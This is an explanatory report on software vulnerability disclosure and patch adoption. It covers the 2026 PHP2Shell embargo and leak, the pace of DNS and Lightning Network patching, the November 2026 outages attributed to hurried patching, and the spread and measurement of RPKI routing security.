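A PHP developer saw the first signs of one of these flaws in 2024, while repairing a problem from an outside audit. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), the security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback. One might break existing websites, another might create a new way to overload servers, and a third would require changes to many third-party extensions. The team needed consensus to choose a fix and could not reach it. Nobody had yet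 shown that an attacker could use the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation calls this a structural failure.

On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began to audit PHP under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to otherwise restricted AI models for security work (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). On 11 August a Calif researcher reported that attackers could exploit the flaw. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security company Wiz reported another way to reach it on 24 August. The team had put off a decision on the flaw since 2024, but once researchers had demonstrated the danger, repairing it became the Foundation's top priority. The fix came out 71 days after Calif's report.

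The fix was due for release on 22 October. Large web hosts and the distributors that package PHP received it in advance. At about 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE numbers began to circulate online. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif also published a video of its demonstration by mistake, and that copies spread after the firm deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward by one day. It said it could not have released the fix immediately because packaging was not finished.

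Early on 21 October Chainguard, one of the distributors, published software containing the fix before the others were ready. The Foundation objected that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by pointing to reports that attacks had already begun. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports do not withstand scrutiny and that Chainguard was wrong to publish early.

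That day, companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline until they could patch them. The fix covered only PHP 8.2 and later, and the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it.

### What attackers did with PHP2Shell

Some evidence suggests that attackers knew about the flaws before the leak. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. Amazon also reported some exploitation during the embargo. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*, thinks a few highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Sharing the details with fewer people might have prevented a theft, but only an earlier fix would have helped against attackers who found the flaws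 independently.

After the release, attackers made many attempts, but few succeeded at first. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), a tracking page from a company that watches for attacks with decoy servers, counted 209,276 attempts from 21 to 28 October. Only two succeeded against its vulnerable decoys, both on 28 October and from the same address. These counts don't give the success rate of real attacks, because many attempts may have been crude scans or faulty copies of the attack, and some decoys may not have been vulnerable.

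Attackers also hit real systems. On 28 October, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and that the attacks had reached targets in four countries. Even so, Whittaker wrote two days later that the expected first wave of mass hacking had not come. He credited the embargo, which had "largely held", and luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit.

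The leak is a partial counterexample to Madhavapeddy's claim. On the evening of 20 October, several supposed attacks were circulating among people who had the CVE numbers and copies of the video. The Foundation examined them and found none that worked. A rumour may be enough to exploit a simple flaw, but not one that requires great skill. This evidence is limited, because the Foundation could examine only the attacks that people shared, and the fix followed within a day.

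People still disagree about whether operators overreacted. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked on 3 December whether the episode had been a real emergency or mass hysteria. Operators who took their sites down on 21 October could not have known that working attacks would be scarce for a week, and for many sites a few hours offline did far less harm than a break-in would have.

### Secrecy or speed

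KeyTrap is the strongest argument for secrecy. As far as anyone knows, the flaw had gone unexploited for more than two decades, so another three months added little danger. The suppliers used those months to discard patches that would have failed after release. Operators also had no good way to protect themselves without a patch. They could have turned off DNSSEC checks, but this would have exposed their users to forged answers.

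The BGP flaws are an argument for earlier publication. Juniper's and Nokia's customers could protect themselves by changing a setting, without waiting for new software, and each week's delay in publishing left them without that advice. A deadline also pressures suppliers that would otherwise do nothing. FRR released its patch only after benjojo had published. Without a deadline, a report can sit for years, as some in ISC's queue have.

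AI strengthens the case for speed because it makes other people more likely to find the same flaw while suppliers work in secret. Suppose these rediscoveries happen at random, at a steady average rate. At one rediscovery a year, the chance of at least one during a 100-day embargo is about 24%. At one a month, the chance is 96%, and the suppliers would have to finish in about eight days to bring it back to 24%.

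The real rate of rediscovery is unknown and surely differs from flaw to flaw. Two teams reported the PHP flaw on the same day and a third within two weeks, which suggests a high rate. But Calif was auditing PHP under OpenAI's programme, so the first two teams had a shared reason to look at it that August. All three also reported what they found. The main risk during an embargo is that someone else finds the flaw and uses it in an attack without reporting it, and such cases are much harder to count.

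Eight days would not have been enough for KeyTrap's rounds of patches or for PHP's packaging. A short embargo is therefore most useful where the fix is simple or a safe workaround exists. For harder repairs, suppliers can reduce the damage from a leak by preparing their packages early so they can release on short notice. The PHP project was nearly ready when the leak happened and lost only a day of its schedule. If the leak had come in August, when developers had only started writing the fix, operators would have had little choice but to go offline or wait.

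According to a summary by a reader of Schneier's blog, Madhavapeddy has also suggested that open-source projects develop security fixes in private and release new versions continuously, so that a fix does not wait for the next planned version. Another of the suggestions is that content delivery networks block attacks on a flaw before they reach the websites behind the network. This could protect many sites within hours, but only those that use such a network, and it would not help a resolver or a router.

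### BIND's new routine

ISC, which maintains BIND, has moved to monthly security releases so that operators can plan for them and finished fixes are released sooner. If fixes are ready at random times, they wait about two weeks on average for the next monthly release. ISC has also postponed the next stable version of BIND, which frees developers to work on fixes.

ISC also publishes test cases with the fix. A test case reproduces the fault, so anyone who packages BIND, or copies the fix into an older version, can use it to check that the repair works. It could also save an attacker some effort, but less and less, because an attacker with a capable AI model can compare the old code with the new and work out what changed. Withholding the test would then mostly inconvenience people trying to install the fix.

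Monthly releases require operators to test and install updates more often. They also do little to speed up fixes for a weakness like KeyTrap, because BIND's maintainers cannot publish a fix on their own schedule without exposing the users of every other resolver.

### AI help for the people who write fixes

AI companies have tried to give defenders a head start through early access to strong models, as Anthropic does under Project Glasswing. PHP was scanned with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in 2026, in an arrangement with the open-source security project Alpha-Omega. The Foundation credits the reports from Calif, OpenAI and Wiz, not that scan, with showing the full danger of the 2024 flaw. Early access can help defenders find flaws first, but it doesn't guarantee they will find the worst ones.

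The value of the head start also depends on who gets it. The reader on Schneier's blog quotes Madhavapeddy as asking for Glasswing access for the OCaml team, and adds that Madhavapeddy was using his own Claude account and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Small projects that much other software depends on may therefore lack the best tools. If the models Madhavapeddy could get without special access were good enough to find a flaw from a rumour, attackers can use them too.

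Discovery is also easier to speed up than repair. Most of Glasswing's findings have no known CVE yet, and each needs attention from someone who understands the code. AI can save these people time. PHP's security team uses it to check reports and group those with the same cause, which helps because more than 100 reports since July have been invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. But people still make every decision and work on every patch.

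In 2024, PHP's team had several possible fixes but could not agree on which drawback to accept, so writing patches faster would not have solved its main problem. The team has since begun to allow majority decisions, which may save more time on the next such flaw than a better model would. The developers who fixed KeyTrap similarly had to decide how far to depart from the DNSSEC standard and which unusual domains to risk cutting off.

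AI could help more with testing patches. KeyTrap's patches improved because skilled researchers kept attacking the drafts, but few suppliers have such people available for every flaw. The LAPRAD team's method has already found ways around released patches. Suppliers could use it on their own drafts during an embargo and discard the weak ones before release.

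## How quickly operators install a released fix

A released fix protects users only after operators install it. Few operators announce when they do, so researchers usually infer it from how a system behaves. In July 2008, DNS suppliers released a fix that anyone running a busy DNS server could detect on other operators' systems, and the measurements that followed are still among the most detailed for any DNS weakness.

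### The DNS fix of July 2008

On 8 July 2008, almost all suppliers of resolver software released fixes for a weakness that researcher Dan Kaminsky had found. The weakness made cache poisoning much easier. In this attack, someone plants a false answer in a resolver's cache, and the resolver passes it on to its users. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates disclosures, arranged the joint release. The plan gave operators about a month to patch before the details came out.

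Until then, most resolvers had sent all their queries from a single port, a number that identifies one end of a connection. The fix made them vary the port at random, so a forger had far more to guess. A DNS server that received many queries from a resolver could also tell from the ports whether that resolver had the fix.

Austria's national computer emergency response team, CERT.at, was well placed to do this because it is run by the registry for .at domains. *Patching Nameservers* (Lendl and Kaplan, 2008) describes how the team used the logs of one .at server in Vienna, which received about 35 million queries a day from 750,000 addresses. The team kept only the Austrian addresses that sent at least ten queries a day, which left about 4,000. The logs already contained port numbers, so the team could also look back to the days before the announcement.

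They gave each resolver a daily score between 0 and 1:

score = (port changes ÷ queries) × (different ports ÷ queries)

A resolver that sends 100 queries from one port scores 0, while one that uses a new port for each query changes port 99 times and scores 0.99. The formula needs both parts because two unpatched resolvers can share one public address. Their queries may alternate between two ports, which gives 99 changes but only two different ports, so the score is about 0.02. The divisor in the second part is capped at 65,536, the number of possible ports. The team classed a resolver as patched if its average rose from below 0.2 to above 0.8.

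On 4 July, before the announcement, about 15% of the resolvers already varied their ports, probably because they ran one of the few programs that had always done so. The table shows how that share changed, with figures from the original study and from Lendl's update to *Patching Nameservers* (2008). It covers only resolvers that appeared regularly in the logs, so its share of already protected resolvers is slightly lower.

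| Status | Resolvers, 21 July | Resolvers, 27 July | Queries, 21 July | Queries, 27 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpatched | 66% | 62% | 50% | 42% |
| Patched since the announcement | 15% | 20% | 28% | 36% |
| Already protected | 12% | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| Partly protected or unclear | 8% | 6% | 15% | 16% |

Two weeks after a warning of almost unprecedented urgency, about two thirds of the resolvers were still unpatched, and those resolvers sent half of the queries. Alexander Klink of the security firm Cynops found a similarly slow rate of patching among visitors to Kaminsky's online test.

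By 24 July, well before the planned month was up, someone had published working attack code. CERT.at had also contacted operators, and the Austrian press had covered its findings. Lendl hoped for a clear improvement over the following weekend, but the unpatched share fell by only four percentage points. The patched share grew by about 1.2 points a day before 21 July and by about 0.8 points a day over the next six days. The method averages several days of scores, so it may have missed some of the latest repairs, but there is no sign that the attack code led operators to patch faster.

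### Fast starters and a long tail

The daily counts show that many operators patched soon after the announcement. The number of newly patched resolvers dropped over the first weekend, which suggests that people were installing the fix by hand during working hours. A few of the busiest resolvers had the fix within two days, and the rest changed little.

By 21 July, patched resolvers made up 15% of the total but sent 28% of the queries, because some of Austria's largest internet providers had patched early. Patched resolvers probably served an even larger share of users, since caching saves more queries per user at a large resolver than at a small one.

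The share of queries better indicates how many people are at risk, while the share of resolvers better indicates how many operators still have to act. After a large provider patches, the remaining risk is spread across thousands of small operators, and each one that patches reduces it very little.

CERT.at continued its measurements for two years. Lendl's *Port Randomization 2 Years After VU#800113* plots the scores to July 2010, both by server and by query, but gives no totals. The Measurement Factory's annual DNS survey found that in November 2008, four months after the release, about one in four DNS servers still did not vary their ports, according to Brian Prince's *One in Four DNS Servers Unpatched for Kaminsky Security Flaw, Study Finds* (2008). The company estimated that 11.9 million name servers were reachable from the internet.

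These figures don't form a single curve falling from 62% to 25%, because the Austrian study covered busy resolvers in one country, while the survey covered DNS servers everywhere, including many with few users. But both show that a large minority of servers can remain exposed for months after the release of a fix that almost everyone in the field has heard of.

The early Austrian figures also resemble an older result for web servers. Suppliers fixed flaws in the encryption software OpenSSL in 2002, but the security researcher Eric Rescorla found that more than two thirds of the affected servers were still vulnerable two weeks after disclosure.

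### Upgrades on the Lightning Network

A weak incentive might explain why DNS operators were slow, since a poisoned cache mainly harms their users. By comparison, node operators on the Lightning Network, a payment system built on Bitcoin, keep their own funds in their nodes, and a software flaw can put that money at risk.

Lightning nodes generally do not announce which software version they run. Kumar (2026), in *Who Patches the Lightning Network?*, inferred the version from the list of features each node announces, because new releases add or retire features. Kumar compared these lists with 814 daily snapshots of the network from May 2023 to October 2026. Some nodes running the program Core Lightning do state their version, and for these the method was exactly right in 132 of 136 cases. The method cannot detect small patch releases that leave the features unchanged, so it measures moves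 from one main release to the next.

For LND, another Lightning program, half of the nodes on an older version upgraded within 88 days of a new release, and 76% did so within a year. Core Lightning's nodes took a median of 137 days. Having money at stake therefore did not make operators fast. It may have helped somewhat, because the largest quarter of LND nodes took a median of 75 days and the smallest quarter took 135. But this pattern did not hold for every release. LND 0.20 reached half of the nodes after 79 days, but took 118 days to reach nodes holding half of the money.

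Operators who had already fallen behind were the least likely to catch up. An LND node more than one version behind had about one fifth the odds of upgrading in any given week. The operators who are late to install a fix are therefore partly the same ones each time, and they will not upgrade at the rate of the early upgraders even if given longer.

Kumar also tested whether publishing a vulnerability made operators update faster. Of the 12 disclosures with enough data, only Core Lightning's, in July 2026, had a clear effect. The share of affected nodes that moved to a later version each week rose from 1.6% to 6.2%. Even at the higher rate, it would take about 11 weeks for half of them to update. The increase came mainly from nodes that were one version behind.

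On 11 August 2026, LND's developers disclosed six vulnerabilities, 446 days after fixing them, but the weekly upgrade rate stayed at 1.4%. Two months later, 71% of the exposed nodes were still running an affected version, 10% had upgraded and the rest had gone offline.

These results probably understate operators' response to an ordinary security release. Lightning developers tend to publish the details long after the fix, with a median gap of 256 days, so that users can upgrade before attackers know what to look for. By then, attentive operators have upgraded, and those still exposed have ignored at least one release for months. In July 2008, by contrast, the warning came out with the fix and reached everyone at once. The Austrian figures are therefore the better guide to the first weeks after a release, while the Lightning figures better show how the slowest operators behave.

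In August, Core Lightning's maintainers made an emergency request that operators who could not upgrade restart their nodes offline. Within two days, 23.4% of nodes on the newest version had gone offline, compared with 11.0% of those on older versions. Most of the response therefore came from operators who had already fixed July's vulnerabilities.

### What holds up installation

In 2008, lack of staff was the most common reason for not patching. DNSstuff, a company that offers DNS tools, surveyed 466 people that autumn, and about 31% had not patched or did not know whether they had. More than 45% said they lacked the in-house resources, 30% did not know about the weakness, and 24% felt they lacked the expertise. A more prominent warning could have helped only those who did not know about the weakness. Much richer organizations also run short of staff when many fixes arrive at once. Hendrix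 and Faler note that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had found.

Testing and scheduling add more time. Many updates require a restart, and restarting a router closes its BGP connections, so its neighbours have to send traffic another way until it is running again. Operators tend to save these updates for a maintenance window, a low-traffic period they announce in advance. Resolvers are usually easier to update, because an operator with several can restart them one at a time.

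Many operators also wait for someone else to package the fix. On the Lightning Network, many small nodes run on Umbrel, a home server system with its own app store. The three largest waves of LND upgrades, of 262 to 385 nodes each, came about a day after Umbrel published a new version. Umbrel published those versions 19 to 41 days after LND's developers released them. That delay is between a fifth and a half of the 88-day median, and node owners could not have shortened it without leaving Umbrel.

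Packagers can also reach people whom the original developers cannot. In August 2026 the developers of the payment software BTCPay Server told users to install a security release, which included a newer version of LND. The next day operators upgraded 114 LND nodes, 48 of which had skipped at least one earlier LND release. The warning was about BTCPay itself, so these operators may not have known that they were also fixing flaws in LND.

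Suppliers normally write fixes only for versions they still support. An operator on an older version has to upgrade to a supported one first, which may break other software. Many of the systems exposed to October's PHP flaws may therefore never receive the fix.

The owner of an embedded device often cannot install a fix until the manufacturer acts. A home router or network appliance may contain a DNS or routing program that its owner has never heard of. After the program's maintainers publish a fix, the manufacturer has to build and test new firmware that includes it, and then the owner or internet provider has to install the firmware. If the manufacturer has stopped supporting the model, the fix does not reach the device.

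Counting abandoned systems that have gone offline can make the share of outdated systems look larger than it is. On the last day of Kumar's data, the network's records listed 2,689 LND nodes with a version from before May 2025, or 42% of all LND nodes. Only 434 of these were still running, and they made up 12.5% of the live nodes. An abandoned Lightning node is harmless once it goes offline, but a forgotten DNS server may keep answering queries for years and should be counted if it does.

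These delays matter more now that fixes arrive more often. If BIND's users took as long to update as LND's, fewer than half would install a monthly security release before the next one appeared. BIND's users may well be faster, since a BIND security release usually changes less than a new version of LND, and some distributions install such updates automatically. But an operator who takes three months to install each update would always be missing some published fixes.

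### The outages of November 2026

Operators can shorten these delays by testing less, but they risk breaking the service they are trying to protect. A series of outages between 12 and 17 November 2026 led many people to conclude that insufficiently tested fixes had broken services on a large scale. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) collects the public explanations for nine of the outages. The table combines that list with later statements.

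| Date | Organization | Cause the organization gave |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A hidden Windows defect that appeared under heavy load |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | A new router at a site in Arkansas |
| 13 November | Workday | A disaster recovery site that wrote to live databases |
| 13 November | Anthropic | None found |
| 16 November | United Airlines | A technology issue, with no details |
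| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in hardware systems on its own premises |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | None found |

Only the NSA's outage, which disrupted its classified internal network for three days, had an explicit public link to security patching. The agency mentioned only routine maintenance (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*), but Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said that patching PHP had "caused some of these systems to not come back up" as expected (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

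This is good evidence that a security patch caused an outage, but weaker evidence that installing it too quickly did. The outage came 27 days after the PHP fix came out, during maintenance the NSA had scheduled, so taking nearly four weeks to install a patch doesn't guarantee that systems will restart.

Microsoft's outage is the best documented, and hurried patching explains it poorly. A July update introduced the defect while fixing an earlier problem in the servers that direct traffic to Microsoft 365. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that Microsoft rolled out the update gradually over several weeks, and that it then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. A slower rollout would probably not have helped. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used older, weaker hardware that was less prone to it, so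 a test on newer hardware might have caught it. On 12 November, according to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Servers stopped responding, and the others failed in turn as they took on the extra load.

The FAA was replacing old equipment when it had to stop all flights in the United States for more than four hours. Its head told Congress on 1 December that the cause was a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line, according to AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026). Neither this explanation nor Workday's mentions a vulnerability.

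The claim that hurried patching has caused outages comes mostly from people who were not describing a particular failure. Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech outages* (2026) cites security experts and US officials who considered hurried patching a likely major factor in the outages. One of them, Yuval Itzchakov of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours and without full testing. The number of patches had grown, with Microsoft fixing more than 1,200 vulnerabilities that month, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys.

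Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed recent banking glitches on real-time security patching prompted by AI, according to Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*. Wall Street and NSA sources had reportedly told Congress much the same, though Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) relays this from another outlet. Chase mentioned only a software bug, which could have come from a patch, though Chase has not said so.

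Others saw little more than bad luck. Downdetector, a website that collects users' reports of outages, counted 6.4 million reports in the United States that week, about four times the usual number. But Mark Giles, who leads research at its parent company, told Gioino (2026), in *'The whole internet screams at once'*, that the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector recorded four large outages that week, compared with slightly more than one in a normal week. If large outages happened independently at an average of 1.2 a week, about one week in 30 would have at least four. Outages in Downdetector's data have also become rarer since about 2022. However, Downdetector cannot identify what causes an outage, so a fall in other kinds of failure could hide a rise in failures from patching.

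Officials' statements sounded contradictory partly because officials were addressing different questions. The Washington Post's *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (2026) reports that Secretary of State Marco Rubio saw no sign that one outage had led to another, but that he also said companies' patching was sometimes causing short disruptions. Both can be true, because several organizations under the same pressure to patch could each break their own systems without any technical link between the failures.

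Public evidence supports that explanation for one of the nine outages and neither confirms nor rules it out for several more, including Apple's. Vasant Dhar, a data science professor at New York University, complained in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) that no one had "fully explained anything". To settle the matter, each organization would have to publish what it changed, whether the change was a security fix, and how long it had tested it. Companies choose whether to disclose this, and no US agency keeps a public count.

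## How long routing security has taken to spread

A software fix usually reaches half of the systems that need it within weeks or months, but RPKI took about 13 years to cover half of the routes on the older, IPv4 part of the internet. The regional registries that hand out internet addresses began issuing RPKI certificates in 2011, according to *RPKI Now Protects 70% of Internet Routes* (2026) by IPinfo, a company that sells address data. Coverage of IPv4 routes passed 50% in May 2024.

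Coverage measures only how many routes have a signed ROA. The practice of checking BGP announcements against ROAs has spread much less.

### From a ROA to a rejected route

Schulmann and Vogel (2025), in *Pruning the Tree*, describe how a ROA gets from an address holder to the world's routers:

1. The holder obtains a certificate that ties its addresses to a cryptographic key, much as a website's certificate ties a domain name to one. The chain of certificates starts at the five regional registries.
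2. The holder uses its key to sign a ROA. Besides naming the block and the autonomous system that may announce it, the ROA can set a maximum length, which determines how small a piece of the block that system may announce separately.
3. The ROA goes into a public repository, together with a signed list of everything the holder has published there. The list reveals whether anyone has removed or altered a ROA.
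4. Each network that checks routes runs a program called a validator, or uses someone else's. The validator downloads the data from all the repositories, verifies the signatures and produces a plain list of permitted announcements.
5. The network's routers fetch this list and compare incoming BGP announcements with it.

Most holders leave the cryptography to their registry. At ARIN, the North American registry, 98% of the organizations registered for RPKI do so, according to an ARIN presentation (2026).

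*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three possible results of the comparison. An announcement is valid if at least one ROA covers the block, names the right autonomous system and allows a block of that size. It is invalid if ROAs cover the block but none permits the announcement. If no ROA covers the block, the result is "not found".

Suppose a company called Elm holds the 65,536 addresses that begin with 10.20, a block engineers write as 10.20.0.0/16. A larger number after the slash means a smaller block, so 10.20.5.0/24 is the 256 addresses that begin with 10.20.5. Elm runs autonomous system 64500 and signs a ROA that lets 64500 announce the whole block but no smaller piece of it. Another network, Oak, runs autonomous system 64510.

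| Announced block | Announced by | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.20.0.0/16 | Elm | Valid | It matches the ROA |
| 10.20.0.0/16 | Oak | Invalid | The ROA names a different system |
| 10.20.5.0/24 | Elm | Invalid | The block is smaller than the ROA allows |
| 10.30.0.0/16 | Oak | Not found | No ROA covers the block |

Suppose Oak announces 10.20.5.0/24 by mistake. A network called Birch checks origins, so it rejects Oak's announcement and keeps using Elm's route. Its neighbour Cedar does not check origins, so it accepts both routes. Because routers prefer the route to the smallest matching block, Cedar sends traffic for those 256 addresses to Oak. Birch's customers can still lose their traffic if it passes through Cedar on its way to Elm.

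In *RoVista+*, Chung found that a new ROA takes 60 to 120 minutes to affect routes, including about 37 minutes for the step from validator to router. That delay is short compared with the years it takes to persuade people to use the system.

### How far signing has spread

In late 2020, 25% of routes had a ROA, according to *The Internet is Getting Safer*, Plushcap's summary of a Cloudflare post. The share was about a third in early 2022. In *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone*, Madory and Snijders (2024) used NIST's figures to report that it passed half for IPv4 on 1 May 2024. In January 2025 it was about 54% for both IPv4 and the newer IPv6, according to a yearly review on the mailing list of NANOG (2025), a group for North American network operators.

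Several organizations now publish counts, and they count different things. NIST's *Validation Results of Unique IPv4 Prefix/Origin Pairs using Global RPKI* counts each combination of block and announcing network in a day's collected BGP tables. APNIC's *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2025) counts every IPv4 block that one router in Japan can see. IPinfo and Hurricane Electric, a large carrier, each combine IPv4 and IPv6 blocks in their counts.

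| Date | Share of routes | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November 2025 | 57.7% | APNIC, IPv4 |
| February 2026 | 60.3% | NIST, IPv4 |
| 14 February 2026 | 59.4% | APNIC, IPv4 |
| 20 June 2026 | 66.6% | APNIC, IPv4 |
| 29 June 2026 | 67.4% | Hurricane Electric, IPv4 and IPv6 |
| 28 September 2026 | 70.3% | IPinfo, IPv4 and IPv6 |

*Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) gives the 60.3% figure, and *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (Ipregistry, 2026), a company blog post that quotes Hurricane Electric, gives the 67.4%. Most of the gap is real growth rather than disagreement between the sources. APNIC used the same router throughout, and the share it measured rose by 7.2 points between its February 2026 report and the June report on a RIPE mailing list. In both months, APNIC's figure was within a point of the other organization's.

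Some of the remaining difference depends on which addresses are counted. On 26 July, Hurricane Electric found ROAs for 73.5% of announced IPv6 blocks but only 65.6% of IPv4 blocks, so including IPv6 raised its total to 67.2%. That total was slightly lower than in June because the number of announced blocks had grown by 29,000, while the number with ROAs had grown by only about 15,000.

Adoption can also be measured by the share of addresses and traffic that signed routes cover. IPinfo found that 65.0% of announced IPv4 addresses were in valid routes in September 2026, up from 42.7% three years earlier. For years, the share of traffic going to signed routes was higher than the share of routes that were signed, because large content companies and access providers signed early. Kentik, a network monitoring company, estimated that 62.5% of traffic went to valid routes in 2023, when fewer than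 half of routes had a ROA. The figure rose to 70.3% in May 2024 and about 74% in January 2025.

By IPinfo's count, the share of valid routes rose by 16.4 percentage points in the year to September 2026, after rising three to four points in each of the previous two years. Madory and Snijders had expected growth to slow eventually as the easy cases ran out. China's rapid signing accounted for almost 60% of that year's gain when counted by addresses, and growth elsewhere was about as fast as the year before. Extrapolating from the latest figures would therefore be a poor way to predict when the rest of the world will sign.

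### Addresses without a ROA

*ru-RPKI-ready* (Gouda, Fontugne and Testart, 2025) reports that by early 2025, 49.3% of the organizations that held addresses directly from a registry had signed at least one ROA, and 44.9% had signed ROAs covering all their addresses. Most organizations that started therefore finished, which suggests that starting is the main obstacle.

Gouda and colleagues sorted the unsigned blocks by how hard they would be to sign. They considered a block ready if its holder already had an RPKI certificate for it and had not passed it on to a customer, and if no one announced a smaller piece of it separately. By this standard, 47% of unsigned IPv4 blocks and 71% of unsigned IPv6 blocks needed little technical work. Ten organizations could have raised global coverage by 7% for IPv4 and 19% for IPv6.

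The other blocks are harder because signing them carelessly can cut someone off. Suppose Elm leased 10.20.5.0/24 to a customer called Fern before signing anything. Fern announces those addresses from its own autonomous system, and other networks accept the route because its status is "not found". When Elm signs a ROA for its whole block, Fern's route becomes invalid. Elm has to identify every such customer and arrange ROAs for them before it signs its own.

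A company that has leased out addresses for decades may have poor records of who uses them. Gouda and colleagues found no recommended procedure for planning ROAs, and published their own with a tool that shows which address blocks depend on each other. Some holders must also activate RPKI at their registry or settle a legal agreement before they can create ROAs. Even then, they may not create any. About 15% of the organizations registered with ARIN had none.

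The study predates most of 2026's growth, so some of the blocks it classed as easy probably have ROAs by now. If so, a larger share of the remaining blocks needs coordination between companies.

Unsigned blocks also delay the last stage of repair, in which networks reject routes without a ROA. James Bensley wrote on the NANOG mailing list (2026) that operators are "years away" from this stage, because it would require more than 95% of blocks to have a ROA. In June 2026, 352,242 IPv4 blocks visible from APNIC's router still had none.

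### Who checks

Researchers can count ROAs by downloading them, but they can't directly see whether a network's routers reject invalid routes. *RoVista* (Ashiq, Aben and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to infer this from outside the network.

RoVista looks for servers that other networks can reach only through an invalid route. It then tests whether ordinary computers in the network under study can exchange traffic with those servers. The researchers don't control these computers, so they rely on ones that number all their outgoing packets with a single counter. Unexpected jumps in the counter show that the computer has sent packets to someone else. If the computers cannot reach the servers, the researchers infer that somebody has filtered the invalid routes.

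If a provider rejects an invalid route, its customers never receive it, so they look protected even if they check nothing themselves. Chung, who worked on RoVista, adds that as more networks reject invalid routes, the number of blocks the method can use for testing has fallen from 40 or 50 to around five.

Chung's newer system, RoVista+, creates its own invalid route. The team announces a block of its own addresses and runs the repository that holds the block's ROA. It gives one validator a test ROA that makes the announcement invalid and gives all other validators a ROA that keeps it valid. A network that loses contact with the team's addresses is probably getting its data from that one validator. Timing helps show who did the filtering, because a filtering provider's customers all lose contact at once, while networks that check routes themselves lose it at different times.

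RoVista+ measured 21,827 networks and found that 2,942 (13%) were protected, but only 1,127 (5%) checked routes themselves. About three fifths of the protected networks therefore got their protection from a provider.

Other figures are higher because they measure something broader. Hermoso reports that 26.6% of APNIC's vantage points were behind networks that checked origins in early 2026. *Beyond Origin Validation* (Servillo, Spadaccino and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 28,000 networks in which 12.3% had full protection and 36.2% had none. The rest were partly protected, typically because some of their routes came through a provider that checks and others did not.

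Even so, checking routes has a large effect, mainly because the largest carriers reject invalid ones. IPinfo counted how many of the routers that feed two public collections of BGP data received each route. A typical valid route reached 596 routers, a typical route without a ROA reached 595, and a typical invalid route reached two.

This comparison probably overstates what checking achieves. Some invalid routes are internal routes that a network accidentally shares with a collector, and these would not have spread anyway. Madory and Snijders left out routes that appeared in fewer than ten collector feeds. The average invalid route in their count still reached 62.5 feeds in April 2024, down from 82.5 in early 2022.

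Operators put off checking routes because a mistake can disconnect their own customers. Signing is less risky, and Hermoso notes that the tools for it are well established. Many invalid routes come from errors, not attacks. A network that rejects them may lose access to a legitimate website because somebody else made a mistake in a ROA, and its customers will blame the network. CableLabs (2026), a research organization for the cable industry, reports that more than 6,000 address blocks were invalid on any given day between January 2023 and July 2024. Some providers also refuse the legal terms that ARIN attaches to its data, so they can't check routes against ARIN's ROAs.

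### Where traffic to invalid routes goes

Even an operator that rejects invalid routes knows only which neighbour will receive its traffic. Tian and colleagues tried to find out where such traffic ends up. Between April and July 2026 they ran 169.5 million traceroutes, tests that list the routers along a path, from 1,811 networks towards 2,764 IPv6 blocks with invalid announcements. Many routers do not answer, so the researchers compared each partial path with the paths in public BGP data. They looked for networks or links, at most two steps from the destination, that appeared only on paths to one of the possible origins.

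Fewer than 10% of the tests went only towards the invalid origin when a valid or unsigned route was also available, compared with 25.1% when the invalid route was the only one. Most of the other tests with only an invalid route stopped early, apparently because networks had discarded that route. The researchers checked this explanation with 25 blocks whose routes later became valid, and 91% of the tests that had previously failed to show a direction then continued towards the origin.

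Invalid routes that looked like honest mistakes spread further than unexplained ones. When no other route existed, an average of 30.1% of networks sent traffic towards an invalid origin that had an innocent explanation, such as a ROA with too strict a maximum length. For unexplained origins, the figure was 9.7%. Operators may be making exceptions to keep legitimate sites reachable, although their motives can't be confirmed from the study.

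In the round of tests on 30 June, 99.4% of networks sent traffic towards at least one invalid origin. For an average block with no alternative, 8.7% of the networks that APNIC had measured as rejecting more than 99% of invalid routes still sent traffic towards an invalid origin. The researchers found three blocks where more than half of the tests reached an invalid origin, even though the valid route was visible in far more networks than the invalid one. As with Birch and Cedar, a carrier further along the path had accepted a route to a smaller block.

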